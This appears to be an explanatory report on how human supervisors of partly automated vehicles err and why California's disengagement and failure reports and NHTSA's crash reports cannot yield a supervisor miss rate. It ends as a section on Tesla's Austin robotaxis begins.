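# What field data show about human supervisors of partly automated vehicles

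## What a human supervisor does and how errors would be measured

Many vehicles on public roads now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for part of a trip while a person stays ready to take over. That person may be the car's owner, a driver paid to sit in a developer's prototype, or an operator in an office who connects to the vehicle over a data link. All three are supervisors, people who watch a vehicle drive itself and are responsible for intervening when it errs.

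The safety of a partly automated vehicle depends on how often the automation makes a dangerous mistake and how often the human supervisor fails to correct it. Very little public data exists on how often supervisors fail, partly because it is awkward to measure.

### Levels of automation and kinds of supervisor

SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industries, defines the usual terms in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for supervision. At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards, what SAE calls an automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. A person in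 a Level 3 car may stop watching but has to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop without human help, and Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

In practice, Levels 2 and 3 differ largely in how much warning the driver gets. Under iTeh's version of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a text SAE shares with the international standards body ISO, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests help. A Level 2 driver is not guaranteed that time, and the feature may switch off just as it reports a fault or let the vehicle drift towards a barrier without any message. SAE does not class that drift as a system failure if it results from an inherent design limit.

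SAE assigns levels by the role that the designers intend for the human, regardless of what the human does. *Driving Automation Definitions* summarizes this as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". In SAE's example, someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

Car owners mostly encounter the supervisor's job in Level 2 systems. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes that job in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver picks a destination and starts the system. The car then handles steering, braking, lane choice and intersections while the driver keeps watching in case it hesitates or does something odd. According to the paper, most trips need no intervention.

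A test driver does much the same job in a prototype that its developer hopes will eventually drive without a human. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a January 2026 draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who monitors the road, supervises the system and can take over immediately. Under the draft, that person's presence does not affect whether the vehicle counts as an autonomous test vehicle. So a prototype can count as Level 4 and an owner's car as Level 2 even though the people behind the wheel have nearly identical jobs. Neither can rely on a warning, so both have to keep watching a vehicle that mostly drives well, notice its mistakes themselves and correct them in the time left. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* extends the comparison to ordinary cruise control, whose user already supervises the car's control of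 its speed.

Findings about one group should therefore provide some evidence about the other, but only limited evidence, because the groups differ in training, hours and pay.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, publishes a voluntary best practice for test drivers of Level 4 and 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2019). It recommends that developers hire people with at least three years' driving experience and no serious recent violations, screen them for drugs, and look for candidates who expect the technology to fail. Trainees should start in the classroom, move to a closed course where instructors inject faults for them to handle, and then drive on public roads under supervision. A second person should ride along during early testing. Developers should also use driver monitoring, which relies on sensors to check whether the supervisor is watching the road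 or holding the wheel. These recommendations describe what developers consider proper, and some test drivers may not receive all of it. Owners of partly automated cars, by contrast, need only an ordinary licence.

Long shifts may offset some of the advantage that professional supervisors get from training. AVSC suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated operation but says there is no definitive research on shift limits for this work. Recruiters' advertisements online in 2026 give a rough idea of conditions. Royalty Staffing's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Driver* offered $21 to $27 an hour for shifts of eight and a half hours, Trucking People's *Autonomous Vehicle tester (Field Data Collection)* offered $29 plus bonuses in San Francisco, and CareerBuilder's *Autonomous Vehicle Operator (AM/PM)* listed four to eight hours of driving per shift. Owners are unpaid and can switch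 the system off when bored or tired. A trained supervisor in the seventh hour of a shift is not obviously more alert than an untrained owner twenty minutes into a commute, so it isn't safe to assume that professionals miss less than owners do.

Remote operators fit the role of supervisor less closely. California's draft distinguishes the remote driver, who brakes and steers in real time, from the remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information or a revised goal but does not drive. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, says its staff are remote assistants. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that about 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43. They respond when the software requests information, and the software can reject their advice. They cannot watch every vehicle continuously, so they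 have little chance of catching an error that the vehicle has not flagged. Their own errors would mostly be slow or bad answers. Waymo has not disclosed how often they step in.

Some deployments combine in-vehicle and remote supervision. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's 2025 robotaxi pilot in Austin began with a safety driver in the passenger seat, away from the wheel and pedals, and remote staff who could watch and potentially intervene. There has been little guidance on remote supervision. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) excludes remote test driving on the grounds that too little was known about it to offer even preliminary advice.

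### One intervention, step by step

SAE's breakdown of the driving task includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, preparing a response, and carrying it out. For a supervisor, these can be grouped into four steps: notice, understand, decide and act. A supervisor would need to take all four if, for example, a car under partial automation came up behind a truck stopped half in its lane and the automation did not slow down.

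The supervisor first has to notice a problem. Someone looking at a phone will not notice it, and this is the error most people have in mind after the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona.

A supervisor can look at the truck and still not realize that it is stationary, or can see that it is stationary but not realize that the automation isn't going to brake. Only the second mistake is specific to supervising automation, because an ordinary driver does not have to predict what the car will do. For this reason, AVSC wants test drivers to learn the weaknesses of each sensor on the vehicle, and it lists their two duties as anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle.

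The supervisor then decides whether to wait or take over. Waiting is often reasonable, since the automation usually does brake, but a car at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres each second, and a supervisor who waits for the system to brake may act too late. Finally, the supervisor acts, and even a prompt action can be wrong, such as braking too little or swerving into an occupied lane. Koopman (2019), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, reduces these steps to two probabilities, that the supervisor does not react in time and that the supervisor reacts incorrectly. These are probably enough for estimating risk, but separating the steps helps in working out what to fix, because an alarm that gets a driver's eyes back on the road does not help a driver who was already looking.

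Believing that the automation is on when it is off is an error that fits none of the four steps. It can happen after a nudge of the wheel or a tap on the brake disengages the system. The supervisor may be alert and watching the road but not steering, because they expect the system to steer. For this reason, AVSC's training list includes recognising whether the system is engaged.

Supervisors can also err by taking over when the automation would have handled the situation. Such takeovers are usually, but not always, harmless. Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) describes a collision in Mountain View, California, in October of that year. A Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 miles per hour in the second lane when a car on its left began to move over to get around a box truck. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and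 started changing into the third lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 miles per hour had just entered that lane to pass. The minivan and motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

Simulating what the software would have done without a takeover can help show whether the takeover was needed. In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's chief executive wrote that the test driver had not seen the motorcyclist, that the software had been tracking both vehicles, and that in simulation it would have avoided a collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) was openly sarcastic about this claim, which comes from the party with the most to gain from it. Such a simulation also has to assume what the other road users would have done next. Even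 so, the same article reports that Waymo runs one after every takeover, and it is hard to think of another way to separate needed interventions from needless ones at scale.

Waymo ticked the box for "conventional mode" on its form because a human was driving by the time of the impact. A count of only autonomous-mode crashes would therefore exclude this one.

### The miss rate and its missing denominator

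A needed intervention is an occasion on which harm or a serious conflict would follow unless the supervisor acted. A missed intervention is a needed one that never came, came too late, or was wrong. The miss rate is then

$$m = \frac{\text{missed interventions}}{\text{needed interventions}}$$

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the vehicle and its supervisor as one system. Its failure rate includes the rate of automation failures multiplied by the share of them that the supervisor does not handle successfully. If $f$ is the number of needed interventions per mile and $m$ is that share, the supervisor lets through $f \times m$ failures per mile. Needless takeovers that cause crashes add to this.

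The product alone is not very informative, as a made-up example shows. In fleet A, the automation needs a supervisor to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and supervisors miss 1% of those occasions. In fleet B, it needs one to intervene once every 10,000 miles, and supervisors miss 10%. Both fleets have one missed intervention per 100,000 miles, although B's supervisors are ten times as likely to miss one when it is needed. Someone with only the crash count could not tell the fleets apart, or say whether better software or better supervision would help more. This matters more if, as Koopman argues, supervisors get less reliable as failures get rarer.

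A supervisor's miss rate is hard to measure because it requires a count of all the occasions on which the supervisor needed to act, and neither crash files nor takeover logs provide one. Crash files contain the misses that ended badly and none of the successful rescues, so a miss rate calculated from them alone would be close to 100%. Takeover logs contain the occasions on which somebody acted, including many on which nobody needed to, and omit near misses in which the supervisor did nothing, so a miss rate calculated from them would be far too low.

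Disengagements, the occasions on which the automation switches off, are not a reliable measure of needed interventions, because people use the word for any switch-off, including the end of a planned test or a driver's rest break. AVSC avoids the word for that reason. Official requirements have not supplied a better measure so far. SAE's guidance on road testing leaves out the collection of data on test drivers' performance. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the adoption of the state's new rules in April, lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled among the things companies must report. These are useful, and miles are needed to calculate $f$, but none of them is a count of needed interventions.

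An adequate record would start from the road and not from the supervisor's actions. Reviewers would go through video and sensor data for every mile, with simulation where it helps, and mark each occasion on which the automation was heading for harm, whether or not anyone took over. For each occasion the record would hold:

- where the supervisor was looking, and when the hazard first became visible
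- whether the automation was on, and whether the supervisor thought so
- when the supervisor acted, and what the action was
- what happened afterwards, near misses included

Measuring the supervisor's errors would also require the total miles driven and a separate list of needless takeovers. The supervisor's belief about the automation is the only item that no sensor records directly, so somebody would have to ask. Developers may already have much of the other data. AVSC tells them to record driver monitoring data and to document every unplanned intervention and its outcome. A company that did this and also simulated each takeover would have some of the data needed to calculate a miss rate, but it would still lack records of the occasions when nobody intervened and there was no collision.

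### How much a clean record can show

Suppose a developer did keep such a record and found no misses in $n$ needed interventions. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it is $m$, and if each intervention is independent of the others, the chance of a clean run is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher miss rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. Setting $(1-m)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

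$$m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a supervisor handles $n$ required interventions without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is about $3/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ the bound is 0.3%, or three misses per thousand. If the automation needs intervention once every 1,000 miles, collecting a thousand cases takes a million miles, and the bound still allows one missed intervention every 333,000 miles. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 interventions without a miss. A single miss raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

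These figures are somewhat optimistic. Misses probably cluster in tired drivers at the end of a shift or in one kind of situation that supervisors did not expect, so a thousand interventions provide less information than a thousand independent ones would. The formula also assumes that reviewers found every miss, and it requires $n$, the number of times supervisors had to step in. If a developer reports a million miles without a crash but omits that number, readers cannot bound the miss rate.

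## Reports of test drivers taking control in California

California has kept the best-known public record of test drivers taking control. In 2014 the state began requiring companies that tested self-driving prototypes on its roads to report each year on their disengagements and the circumstances of each. In April 2026 it replaced this requirement with several narrower reports. The old reports are closer to a list of interventions than crash files are, because nearly all of their entries ended without a collision. They still cannot provide a miss rate, and the new reports are in some ways worse for that purpose.

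### What companies had to file

In 2024, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered every company with a permit to test automated vehicles, with or without a person in the driver's seat. Each company had to report by 1 January on the twelve months to the end of November. It had to count each time the automated system was switched off because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. On a plain reading, it did not have to count the times a test driver switched the system off for other reasons, such as a lunch break.

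For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the automation, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. It also reported each vehicle's autonomous miles by month. The initiator was the most informative item about supervision. A test driver who switches off the automation has noticed a problem unaided, which is the harder part of the job, whereas the driver may get some signal to respond to if the automation switches itself off.

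The record leaves out a good deal of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists the exclusions: private roads, other states, simulation, systems below Level 3, and anything a company does under a deployment permit, which allows it to offer its technology commercially. The Level 3 cut-off excludes every owner who supervises a partly automated car. Because of the deployment exclusion, a company's miles can drop out of the record as its service grows.

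Total test mileage has varied widely from year to year. It rose by about 3.3 million miles in the year to November 2023, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*, then fell by half the following year, to 4,498,066. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) divides that figure into 3,945,171 miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without, so a supervisor was in the vehicle for about 88% of the miles. Nine companies left the programme around that time, and 20 permit holders did no testing on public roads. In the year to November 2025 the total was back above 9 million, but the state's announcement did not include the number of miles driven with a test driver.

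Miles per disengagement drew the most attention. Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication, reported that Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, averaged 12,221 miles per disengagement in 2019, and Waymo 13,219. Cruise's average for 2018 was about 5,200, based on its filing, so the figure more than doubled in a year. The increase could have come from better software, easier routes, a narrower definition of a disengagement, or test drivers who stepped in less often. The ratio alone can't distinguish between these causes.

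### What researchers found in the early filings

Banerjee, Jha, Cyriac and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed filings from 2014 to 2017 on 144 vehicles that drove 1,116,605 autonomous miles. The filings recorded 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, an average of one disengagement every 210 miles. The researchers traced 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide what the vehicle does.

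In one annual filing, Waymo attributed 19 of its 63 disengagements to an unwanted manoeuvre by the vehicle, 16 to a perception discrepancy, 13 to hardware, 9 to software, 5 to a wrong prediction of what other road users would do, and one to a reckless road user, according to The Robot Report, a trade news site. These causes all concern the automation or traffic, and none describes how well the test driver handled the problem.

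The Banerjee totals of 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements cannot be used to calculate a miss rate for supervisors. Dividing the 42 accidents by the combined 5,370 cases gives 0.8%, but both counts have gaps, and combining them does not fill those gaps. Some accidents also give the supervisor nothing to correct, as when another driver runs into a stationary test vehicle.

Reaction times look more promising because they measure the supervisor's response directly. The early rule called for companies to report the time between an alert to the test driver and the driver's taking control. *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) reports an average of 0.83 seconds, with similar distributions across companies. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 24 metres in that time. Reaction times lengthened as test drivers accumulated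 autonomous miles, which the paper interprets as growing trust in the system.

That average probably makes supervision look better than it is. It leaves out the worst cases, in which the driver never reacted. It also measures time from an alert, when the automation had already detected a problem. Noticing an error without an alert is a different task and probably takes longer. Reaction times lengthened with experience, which fits the worry that supervisors relax as the automation improves, but the data were observational and came from a handful of companies whose vehicles and routes were changing at the same time.

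Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles' Disengagements*, reviewed the filings from 2014 to 2017 for trends, triggers and average mileage before a failure. They described the data as fragmented and used it to point out shortcomings in the regulation. By 2024 the regulation no longer required filings to include reaction times, which made them less useful for studying supervisors.

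### Missed interventions and company discretion

Since a missed intervention that ends without a crash never appears in these reports, worse supervision can improve the published figure.

Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles with identical software, and each needs 100 interventions. The first fleet's test drivers miss one, so their company reports 99 disengagements, or 10,101 miles per disengagement. The second fleet's drivers miss 20, none of which leads to a crash, so their company reports 80 disengagements, or 12,500 miles per disengagement. The second fleet looks about 24% better because its drivers missed more of the interventions it needed. In 2019, the gap between Waymo and Cruise in miles per disengagement was 8%.

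Companies also had discretion over which takeovers to report, because a takeover counted if safety required it and the company judged whether it did. The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 filings that each company set its own definition. It gave the example of a safety driver who takes over believing that the system is failing, when a later simulation may suggest otherwise. If a company uses such simulations to decide what to report, outsiders have to trust that the simulations are accurate.

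FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) relayed a Reuters report that developers considered the measure neither a relevant nor an accurate gauge of technical progress. They had an interest in saying so, but they were largely right.

More troubling, publishing the counts may have made test drivers slower to intervene. A company that expects the press to rank it by miles per disengagement benefits from fewer takeovers. It could tell its drivers to give the software more time before stepping in, or it could let them take over freely and leave the needless cases out of its filing. The second option is safer and the old rule allowed it, so the pressure probably had much of its effect on the filings, though some may still have reached the drivers. A test driver who knows that every takeover leads to a review, and perhaps to an entry in a state file, may hesitate,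 and at highway speed a car travels about 15 metres in half a second.

A drop in takeovers looks the same in the filings whether the software improved or the drivers became more reluctant to take control. A company could test for reluctance by measuring the time between each hazard becoming visible and the driver taking control, then comparing its California drivers with drivers who supervised the same software in a state that published no counts. If the California drivers took control later on similar roads, that would suggest that publishing the counts made them more reluctant.

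The state routinely cautioned that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across different companies". This did little to reduce companies' incentive to discourage takeovers, since the filings named each company and anyone could calculate its takeover rate. The 2026 rules address this better by excluding precautionary takeovers from the count. If this works as intended, a cautious test driver will not hurt a company's reputation. The change may improve safety, but it also removes information about when test drivers choose to take control.

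### Why the state changed the rules

The California DMV's first draft of the new rules, released for comment in April 2025, still had a section on disengagements. The department later removed the section. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, industry commenters objected that disengagements, immobilised vehicles and system failures all capture similar situations, and that disengagements have the weakest connection to safety because they often happen for routine or discretionary reasons. The department accepted this argument and adopted the system-failure measure that commenters had advocated.

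In its reasoning, the department describes the former rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the text in force in 2024 covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. Companies may have reported more than they had to, or the department may have been describing the practice rather than the text. Either way, the state could have tightened the definition instead of removing the category, for instance by asking companies to mark each takeover as precautionary or necessary and explain the judgement.

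California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text approved on 28 April 2026, sets out these duties for companies that test:

| What the company reports | Type of testing | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, using the federal crash report | With or without a test driver | No delay specified |
| Police notices of traffic violations | With or without a test driver | 1 July 2026 |
| System failures after which a test driver took over | With a test driver | 120 days after the effective date |
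| Immobilised vehicles | Without a test driver | 120 days after the effective date |
| Miles in autonomous mode | With or without a test driver | 120 days after the effective date |
| Hard braking by the automation | With or without a test driver | 120 days after the effective date |

If the effective date is the day of approval, the 120 days ended on 26 August 2026. September would then be the first full month, and its reports on failures and mileage would be due in mid-October and its braking reports at the end of October. Monthly filing improves on the old schedule, under which a disengagement in December could take more than a year to reach the state. The mileage report also separates each vehicle's miles by permit, so readers don't have to rely on press releases to learn how many miles were driven with a test driver and how many without.

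These rules may not last in their present form. According to the law firm Covington, the California Teamsters have promised legal action, and state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or negate the regulations. In June, the California State Assembly (2026) held a hearing with the department's data collection as one of three main subjects.

### System failures and the test driver

The system-failure report is the closest successor to the disengagement report. Companies must report every time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The definition of a failure includes degraded performance. Companies must report these failures whatever their simulations predict would have happened without the takeover, which closes one loophole.

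It is less clear what counts as a malfunction. A dead sensor does, but if every component works and the software misjudges a cyclist's path, a company might argue that the system performed as built and that the test driver corrected a poor decision, not a failure. The 19 unwanted manoeuvres in Waymo's old filing could raise the same dispute. The reporting form has a code for software issues, which suggests that the state wants at least some of these cases reported, and "degraded performance" could be read broadly. A narrow reading would remove the most relevant interventions from the record, because supervisors are there to catch bad driving by a working system.

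These reports leave out cases where a test driver should have taken control but didn't. One sentence of the California DMV's adopted text requires companies to report all failures of the automation, which on its own would seem to include those that no test driver caught. But the department's statement of reasons clarifies that companies must report a failure only if a test driver takes over. If the automation fails, the test driver does nothing and the vehicle misses a truck by luck, the company has nothing to report under this requirement.

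California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has fields for the permit type, date, time, coordinates and one or more of nine cause codes. It has no field for who noticed the problem, whether the vehicle gave a warning, how long the test driver took to respond or whether the response was adequate. The old report did identify who had initiated the disengagement. Without that field, the reports don't distinguish takeovers prompted by an alarm from those prompted by the test driver's own observation.

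Researchers could still use the precise times and places to check whether failures cluster at certain junctions or late at night, and to match failures to crashes. The template also covers Level 3 vehicles under deployment permits, which the disengagement reports left out. Makers of privately owned cars in that group must report each failure but may omit its time and location. These reports could eventually give a rough count of failures in cars whose owners are allowed to stop watching the road, though they would again omit how the owners responded.

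The department can also require sensor data and camera footage from up to 30 seconds before a failure, including the automation's braking and steering commands. This would help reviewers judge whether the takeover was needed. The rule's list of examples does not include driver-monitoring video, which reviewers would need to judge the supervisor, but the list is open-ended, so the department could presumably request it.

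### The hard-braking threshold

The hard-braking report is the most precisely defined of the new measures. A company must report an event if the automation's braking reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a posted limit of 35 miles per hour or more. That deceleration is about half of what gravity produces. If the whole speed loss has to come from the hard braking, braking at barely over the threshold must last about 0.6 seconds to qualify, because half a second would reduce speed by only about 2.5 metres per second.

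Suppose again that a car on a highway, travelling at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second), comes up behind a truck stopped half in its lane. If the automation brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one second, the car slows by 6 metres per second and the company files a report. If the automation detects the truck earlier and brakes at 4 metres per second squared for four seconds, the car slows by 16 metres per second, but the company files no report because the braking was never hard enough.

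Now suppose the automation does not brake at all. The test driver notices at the last moment and brakes at 8 metres per second squared for two seconds, which also slows the car by 16 metres per second. This is the most dangerous of the three cases and the only one in which the supervisor was needed. The case does not meet the definition, because the person did the braking. The state would learn of it only if the company classed the automation's inaction as a system failure. If the test driver had not braked either, and the car had missed the truck, there would be no braking to report.

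The measure reflects the automation's own behaviour, and may do so well. California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has fields for the object the system identified as the reason for braking, the distance to that object and how fast the vehicle was closing on it. One permitted answer is that the system recognised no object, which should reveal vehicles that brake hard for nothing and risk being hit from behind. A test driver could in principle override such braking, but half a second leaves little time, and the form does not record whether anyone tried.

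The department said that it limited reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more dangerous there, and that a looser definition would have included harmless manoeuvres and misled the public. Both points are reasonable, but the threshold also excludes residential streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour, where a test driver may have to watch for children and cyclists.

The new reports should give a better picture of how often the automation fails or brakes hard, but a worse one of the people supervising it. Just two more fields on the failure form, for when the hazard became visible and when the test driver acted, would have provided more information about those supervisors.

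It is unclear whether any other state or country publishes a comparable record. California's filings covered only testing in the state, and the 2026 rules make a small exception for developers of heavy trucks. If these developers want to count some out-of-state miles towards a driverless testing permit, they must give California the same kinds of operational data for those miles as for miles driven in the state.

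## Crash reports and crash rates

California's records leave out car owners and the rest of the country, but the federal Standing General Order covers both. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA called these reports a primary source of information on potential defects. For studying supervisors, they have the opposite gap to California's disengagement reports, because they include failed interventions but omit successful ones.

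### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025 and run until April 2028. They apply to companies that NHTSA names, including carmakers, software developers and fleet operators. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the outcome is serious enough:

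| Outcome of the crash | Partial automation | Automated driving system | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report | Report | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report | Five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle was alone or struck something | No report | Report | 15th of the next month |

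The 30-second window is useful for studying supervision because a crash stays in the record even if the driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact. Waymo's 2018 collision with a motorcyclist would count under this rule, although the company reported it as happening in conventional mode.

The thresholds make owners and test drivers hard to compare. Suppose a car drifts into a barrier and needs a tow truck, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. The developer must report the crash within five days if a test driver was supervising a prototype automated driving system, but the manufacturer doesn't have to report it if an owner was supervising partial automation. The files therefore contain many minor errors from test fleets and only the more serious ones from owners.

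Under the order, a prototype counts as an automated driving system if its developer intends it to become one, even with a test driver aboard. Companies do not always classify their crashes this way. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written using AI and then edited, describes four crashes in September 2026 involving Tesla Cybercabs with steering wheels and test drivers. One happened at 53 miles per hour on a Philadelphia highway, and another put someone in hospital. Tesla filed all four as Level 2. That may be correct if the cars were running the same software owners use. If they were running a prototype of the driverless system, the crashes belong with the automated driving system crashes, and any minor crashes the cars had would be missing from the record.

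The 2025 amendment relaxed several reporting duties. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). They no longer file a monthly report when they have no crashes to list, and usually only one company reports each crash. The amendment also introduced the $1,000 threshold for less severe crashes. Researchers probably lose little useful data from this change, because crashes below the threshold must still be reported if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or hit something. The excluded crashes are mostly minor ones in which another vehicle hit the automated vehicle, and a supervisor could seldom have prevented those.

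### What the reports leave out

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that companies do not have to submit the number of vehicles they operate or the miles those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the data alone.

The count of crashes is also incomplete, especially for cars driven by their owners. A manufacturer has to report only the crashes it learns about. Some cars transmit data moments after an airbag deploys. Others transmit nothing, so the manufacturer depends on the owner to call and mention that the automation was on. A manufacturer with good telemetry can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are no safer.

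No reporting field covers where the supervisor was looking, when the hazard became visible or when the supervisor acted. A company could put these details in the narrative, the free-text account of the crash. But the narrative is one of three fields that a company may claim as confidential, along with the version of the automation and whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions.

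Tesla has used this exception heavily. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported a redacted filing on a fatal crash in New Jersey. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described redacted records of three others. These filings establish that automation was on during the half-minute before each fatal crash, but the public can't tell from them whether the driver had time to intervene.

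### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA can demand data that the public files lack, and its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot shows how much more can be learned from it. Autopilot combines automatic steering, which Tesla calls Autosteer, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. According to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*, the agency opened the investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes. By the time it expanded the investigation in 2022, it had identified sixteen crashes at scenes with emergency or road-maintenance vehicles.

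NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (25 April 2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators examined video, vehicle logs and event data recorders in depth. The other 510 came from Standing General Order reports over the following year, and for these the investigators relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and any video and logs Tesla supplied.

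Many of the 956 crashes provide no evidence about supervision. Investigators attributed 165 to another vehicle, could not classify 131, and found that in 81, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact:

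| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 145 metres in five seconds, so in 59 of the 109 crashes the driver probably had enough time to stop or steer away. But among 135 incidents with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than one second before the crash or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

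Drivers who brake in good time rarely enter the sample, so the 82% is not a miss rate. It does indicate that when interventions fail badly, the driver has usually acted late or not at all, and relatively rarely acted promptly but wrongly.

NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving. That is the most likely explanation for the majority of these crashes, but the timings don't prove it in each case. Some drivers may have seen the hazard and trusted Autopilot to brake. They would probably have braked at the last moment, whereas a driver looking at a phone might never brake. NHTSA's figures combine late braking with no braking, so they can't show how common each was.

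The drivers had also met Tesla's criteria for engagement before they crashed, so those criteria were a poor test of whether a driver was ready to intervene.

A second group of crashes involved confusion about whether the automation was on. In 111 of the 956 crashes, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. A firm nudge of the wheel was enough to do this. The car kept its speed but stopped steering itself and drifted out of its lane. In the detailed sample, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within five seconds of the override. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring when the driver steered and then resumed it automatically, which makes the mistake less likely.

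NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with automation that it let drivers use very freely. Tesla filed a recall of every car with Autopilot in December 2023, before the investigation closed, and accepted in the filing that its controls might be insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision. All the crashes above happened before the recall, so they can't show whether its changes worked.

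### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Standing General Order reports also prompted an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable partial automation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, two of which caused injuries. The suspected defect is that the system fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and so does not warn the driver. Drivers who are used to warnings may take the absence of one to mean that the system can still detect what is ahead.

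NHTSA closed this preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026 without clearing Tesla. According to *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, an article by the parts vendor TParts, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage that the Autopilot investigation also reached. TParts counted five open federal investigations of Tesla in April 2026.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using Full Self-Driving. Its current status is unclear. These violations are a promising subject for research on supervisors, because a car that runs a red light without hitting anyone may still mean the supervisor failed to intervene, and crash reports would not include it.

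### Robotaxis with a monitor on board

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee it calls a safety monitor in each car. The service is one of the few commercial ones with both professional supervisors and published accounts of its crashes.

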